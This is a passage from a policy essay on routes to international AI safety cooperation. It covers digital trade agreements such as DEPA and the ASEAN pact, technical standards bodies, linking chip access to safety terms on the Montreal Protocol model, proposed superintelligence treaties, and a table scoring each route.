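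In the AI article of DEPA's module on new technologies, members recognise the importance of frameworks for the "trusted, safe and responsible use" of AI. They must "endeavour" to promote such frameworks and consider international principles such as transparency and fairness, but they do not have to test models or report incidents. DEPA also has no source code clause, so it leaves regulators freer to examine software than the USMCA or the CPTPP does. *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade*, a study of the Singapore-led agreements, describes those earlier American-designed treaties as aimed at measures that large technology companies saw as impediments to their business.

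China applied to join DEPA on 1 November 2021 (MOFCOM, 2024). In August 2022 the members set up a working group, chaired by Chile, to examine whether China could meet the agreement's standards, as Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry announced at the time. Ministers from China and the four members at the time met in Suzhou on 21 May 2026, discussed the remaining issues and told their negotiators to speed up, according to Zhitongcaijing (2026), a Chinese financial news service. The chief negotiators met by video on 8 September (Yicai, 2026), but China was still an applicant that month.

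Peru moved faster. It applied in May 2023, and by January 2026 the members had agreed that its laws and practices were good enough, according to New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. China's controls on data exports and its blocking of foreign websites are the most likely reasons for the difference. But Canada is also still waiting, so distrust of China cannot explain all of the delay. Joining would carry modest legal risk for Beijing, because DEPA's dispute procedure does not cover its articles on data flows, localisation or equal treatment of digital products. Beijing faces a harder test before entry, when every member can ask how Chinese officials apply their rules.

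Southeast Asia has produced a larger agreement. ASEAN members opened talks in September 2023, finished them in May 2026 (ASEAN, 2026) and signed the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November. It takes effect 180 days after signing, around 13 May 2027. According to Cepeda (2026), the agreement is legally binding and covers data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI. Countries that are ready can start particular projects and let others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, gave the example of a few countries opening data flows in one sector, with safeguards for privacy and national security.

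It is unclear how much the ASEAN agreement requires on AI safety. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) expected it to require shared facilities for testing AI and common safeguards for "high-impact" models. But ASEAN's statement on the end of the talks mentions no such safeguards and lists AI only as one of the emerging technologies covered.

ASEAN's digital economy agreement could even make some safety checks harder. Singapore's trade ministry said the agreement addresses source code protection (Anas Abu Hassan, 2026, *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November*). Civil society groups had already worried that it might limit governments' power to audit source code and algorithms (Consumers' Association of Penang, *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement*). In September, groups asked ASEAN to release the text and protect governments' freedom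 to regulate (Liang, 2026, *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact*). An exception for safety testing would answer much of this concern.

Both agreements raise the question of whether rules matter when the countries that build frontier models have not accepted them. Small states can reply that large ones sometimes adopt rules that small ones wrote. Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed a trade agreement in 2005, the United States joined talks to expand it in 2008, and the result became the CPTPP. But the United States left before that agreement took effect, which shows that a great power can easily abandon a small group's text even after it has spread widely.

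Rules can also affect a great power's companies before its government joins. Alibaba opened two data centres in Malaysia in June and controls the Singapore-based shopping site Lazada, according to *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation* (Pitlo, 2026), a column for China's state news agency. Those businesses will have to follow whatever rules ASEAN members adopt. The digital rules in China's own upgraded trade agreement with ASEAN were due to take effect on 1 December.

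Starting outside the WTO avoids its consensus rule. The 131 participants in an agreement on investment, 79% of the WTO's members, have asked 12 times to add it to the rulebook and failed each time, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). DEPA's founders needed approval only from their own parliaments.

### Technical standards first

Engineers can sometimes agree on how to measure a danger before their governments agree on what to do about it. The main body for AI standards is the joint committee of ISO and the IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. Each country has one vote. A draft becomes a standard if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes oppose it, so neither the United States nor China can block a text alone.

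The United States and China send different kinds of delegates. The US member, the American National Standards Institute, is a private organisation, and most of its experts come from companies. China's member is a government agency that sends engineers from companies and state research institutes. The American institute runs the secretariat of the AI committee, which held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018.

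The ITU is a United Nations agency in which only governments vote, although companies take part in its technical work. Chinese organisations have been especially active there. In 2019 Huawei and several partners proposed that the ITU redesign some of the internet's basic protocols. Western governments and engineers objected that the plan could make state control easier, and the ITU did not adopt it. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2021) accused China of using standards bodies to support its own applications of AI. American companies also try to get their technology into standards, but with less help from their government.

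Standards work has continued through serious disputes. After Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019, American companies feared that discussing technology with it at standards meetings would break export rules. The government began to exempt such discussions in 2020, and Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration also created exemptions. China still wants to take part, and in July 2026 its industry minister, Li Lecheng, called for setting standards jointly with other APEC members (CCPIT, *China-APEC seek even tighter technology ties*, 2026). In November APEC leaders encouraged members to share information on standards and on accrediting the bodies that check products against them.

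Governments can make a standard a legal duty by writing it into law. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. American engineers published a common boiler code ten years later, and most US states have since made it law. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. However, European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for writing those standards.

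Critics doubt that engineers can settle the most important questions. A standard can specify how to test whether a model would help a novice make a nerve agent, but deciding how much help is too much, and whether to stop a release because of it, is a political choice. A standard also takes about three years to write, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time. Anyone can buy a published standard, so it cannot contain the most dangerous test questions.

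Despite these limits, standards can usefully describe procedures, which change more slowly than models. A standard could specify how many attempts a tester makes, which tools the model may use and how to record the result, while laboratories keep the questions secret. ISO and the IEC also published a standard vocabulary for AI in 2022. American and Chinese officials, whose governments use different words, could borrow its definition of an AI system for the incident channel.

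### Access in return for safety

Under linkage, a country or company gets chips, models or customers only if it meets safety terms. The EU already practises one form of linkage by requiring developers that sell in Europe to obey the AI Act. Chip suppliers could do the same by selling only to data centres that accept inspections.

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and other researchers proposed a broader system in 2023. An international organisation would certify countries whose laws met minimum AI standards. Certified countries would not import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or sell those countries specialised chips. Governments would still regulate their own companies, and the organisation would check only whether they did so properly.

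Linkage gives a government more to lose by refusing. In the game with k at one half, a government whose rival cooperates scores 3 by refusing and 2 by cooperating, so it would do better to cooperate if refusal also meant losing access to something worth more than 1. If the rival refuses, the government scores −1.5 by cooperating and 1 by refusing, so the lost access would have to be worth more than 2.5 to make cooperation the better choice whatever the rival does.

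### How the Montreal Protocol grew

The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with non-members. From 1990 members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them either. They also banned imports of some products containing CFCs, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that had not joined could avoid the restrictions by showing that it obeyed the same limits.

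Each new member made it more costly to stay out, because an outsider lost another supplier and another market. South Korea joined in 1992, partly to protect its large exports of cars and appliances.

Trade limits did not satisfy China and India, which argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, with $80 million more to be added if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer countries also had ten more years to meet the original limits. The protocol had about 30 members when it took effect in 1989 and now has 198, including every member of the UN.

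It is hard to tell how much of this growth came from the trade limits, because the fund, the extra time and the falling price of substitutes all encouraged countries to join during the same few years.

### What carries over to AI

AI chips have even fewer suppliers than CFCs did, so a group of chip-producing countries could harm the countries it excluded. Kenya or Thailand might accept safety terms more readily if richer members paid for a testing laboratory and some computing power, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund helped poorer countries comply. The protocol's exemption for outsiders that obey the rules would also be worth copying, because a government could then comply without publicly joining a group led by a rival.

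The main difference between AI and CFCs is that AI has no comparable substitute. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, could sell replacement chemicals, and customers still got working refrigerators. A developer that gives up its most capable model has nothing equally valuable to sell. This matters most for a cap on training, because under a testing duty the developer can still sell the model once it passes. A Montreal-style agreement is therefore much more plausible for testing than for a cap.

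The other difference is rivalry: the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the protocol, but neither gained a military advantage from CFCs. In 2013 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed to work together on reducing hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Three years later the protocol's members adopted an amendment to cut them. The small core led quickly to a global rule because companies again had alternatives to sell.

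With AI, the United States would be both the main supplier of chips and one of the countries whose developers the rules should restrain. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in theory withhold the equipment that American companies need, but all three depend on Washington for security or technology. China would be the obvious target, and it would have good reason to see the terms as a renamed version of the existing chip ban.

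Supporters can answer part of this complaint by applying the same terms to American companies, letting an independent body decide who meets them, and promising to sell chips to anyone who does. The promise is the difficult part because it would mean selling China advanced chips if it met the safety terms, and many in Congress want to withhold them whatever China does. Without the promise, linkage could still influence countries that buy from both powers, but it would give Beijing no reason to comply.

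Atmospheric measurements also helped to enforce the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. An unauthorised training run leaves no similar trace in the air, so linking trade to AI safety rules would depend on verification methods that governments are only starting to test.

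### A treaty against the most dangerous development

Several groups want governments to ban some AI development. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Governments have not done so, and less than a month remains. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

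The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored building. The training cap is a hundredth of the American and Chinese thresholds, and 1,000 H100s could reach it in about a month. Since inspectors might miss a site of that size, the treaty relies on tracking chips before anyone can assemble them secretly.

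The three proposals place the burden of proof differently. Red lines forbid specified conduct and allow everything else. The Future of Life Institute's statement would forbid a whole technology until its developers could show that it was safe, but does not specify who would decide. A cap on computation is easier to measure, but it would stop some harmless models and might miss a dangerous one that needed less computing power.

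Neither Washington nor Beijing supports such a treaty. Each fears that the other would cheat, and current methods could not prove that it was complying. Opponents can also argue that a ban would delay medicines and other benefits to guard against a danger that may never appear. Supporters reply that governments would have no time to design a treaty once the danger was obvious, so they should prepare the text and the monitoring equipment now.

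The Chernobyl disaster shows how quickly governments can act after a shock. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and within five months governments had adopted a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents, which entered into force that October. The convention only required countries to warn one another, and did not limit how many reactors they built. After an AI disaster, governments might agree just as quickly to warn one another, but limits on development would probably still take years.

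### One negotiation or two?

Negotiators could discuss AI safety and digital trade together, which would let countries exchange concessions on subjects they value differently. India might accept testing rules in return for reliable access to models, and American companies might accept inspections in return for duty-free sales. The Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, used this approach. Developing countries accepted rules on patents and copyright in a package that also offered them better access to rich countries' markets for textiles and farm goods.

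A single text would also make conflicts easier to prevent, because those drafting a source code clause would be in the same talks as those who wanted to inspect software. Small governments, which may have few experts, would have fewer meetings to attend. Negotiators have already begun to combine the subjects. Only 2.5% of trade agreements mentioned AI in January 2025, according to Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025), but newer texts do so more often. DCO's *Model Digital Economy Agreement with Commentary* (2026), from an organisation whose members are mostly in the Middle East and Africa, treats AI as one of the policy areas that shape digital trade.

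But a combined negotiation can fail on its hardest subject. WTO members tied the e-commerce moratorium to a plan for WTO reform and lost both in Yaoundé. A safety promise in a trade deal is also easy to withdraw during a trade dispute. If Washington raised a tariff on steel and Beijing responded by stopping its incident notices, a dispute unrelated to AI would make both countries less safe.

AI safety and digital trade also need different participants. A useful rule on testing frontier models could start with the few countries that build them, while a rule on electronic invoices becomes more valuable with every country that accepts it. Trade officials usually publish their texts and consult companies, but experts on AI weapons risks have to keep much of their evidence secret.

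The case for separate talks is stronger, particularly for urgent safety rules between the two powers. But the two subjects still need some connections. Trade agreements should let governments test software for safety, and safety agreements should explain how members may treat products from non-members. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators, for example, worked outside the trade system but consulted an official of the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, on whether their trade limits were compatible with its rules. No country has brought a trade case against those limits.

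### Scoring the routes

The scores below run from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) and reflect conditions in early December 2026. Depth means how much a rule would change what governments and developers do.

| Route | Speed | Depth | Would both powers join? | Survives a political crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China core | 3: the channel exists on paper and needs only working rules | 1: notices and definitions, with no limits on models | 3: both have already agreed to talk | 1: China has cut off contacts in past crises |
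| Open agreements | 2: ASEAN took about three years, and China has waited five to enter DEPA | 2: binding on trade, but DEPA asks only for effort on AI | 1: China has applied to DEPA, and the United States has not | 3: the founders can continue without either power |
| Technical standards | 2: about three years each | 2: precise on methods, but binding only where law or contracts require them | 3: both already take part | 2: the work survived the Huawei dispute, with disruption |
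| Linkage | 2: export licences exist, but a body to certify countries does not | 3: losing chips or customers is a serious penalty | 1: China would suspect containment, and Washington resists outside rules | 1: a government can turn access into a weapon |
| Binding treaty | 1: probably many years, including ratification | 3: it could stop the most dangerous work | 1: neither government supports one | 2: legal duties may last, but inspections can stop |

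Adding up the scores would be misleading, because strength on one point cannot always make up for weakness on another. For example, an agreement that the two powers reach quickly is of little use if neither answers the phone in an emergency, and a treaty that would prevent a disaster has no effect if neither country will sign it.

Some scores depend on the subject. Open agreements would score 3 for depth on electronic contracts but 1 on frontier models. Linkage would score higher on participation if it covered only countries that buy from both powers, such as Brazil and Indonesia, because their governments want the chips and have no frontier laboratories to protect. But Malaysia must consult Washington before signing certain digital agreements, which shows that access can come with terms unrelated to safety.

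The scores for surviving a crisis are the least certain. Engineers kept meeting after 2019 partly because companies on both sides needed compatible products, and that need would shrink if the two spheres stopped sharing parts. Survival also depends on the type of crisis. A confrontation over Taiwan would probably interrupt the US-China core first. An AI accident that hurt people in both countries might persuade their leaders to strengthen it, as Chernobyl persuaded governments to accept a duty to warn.
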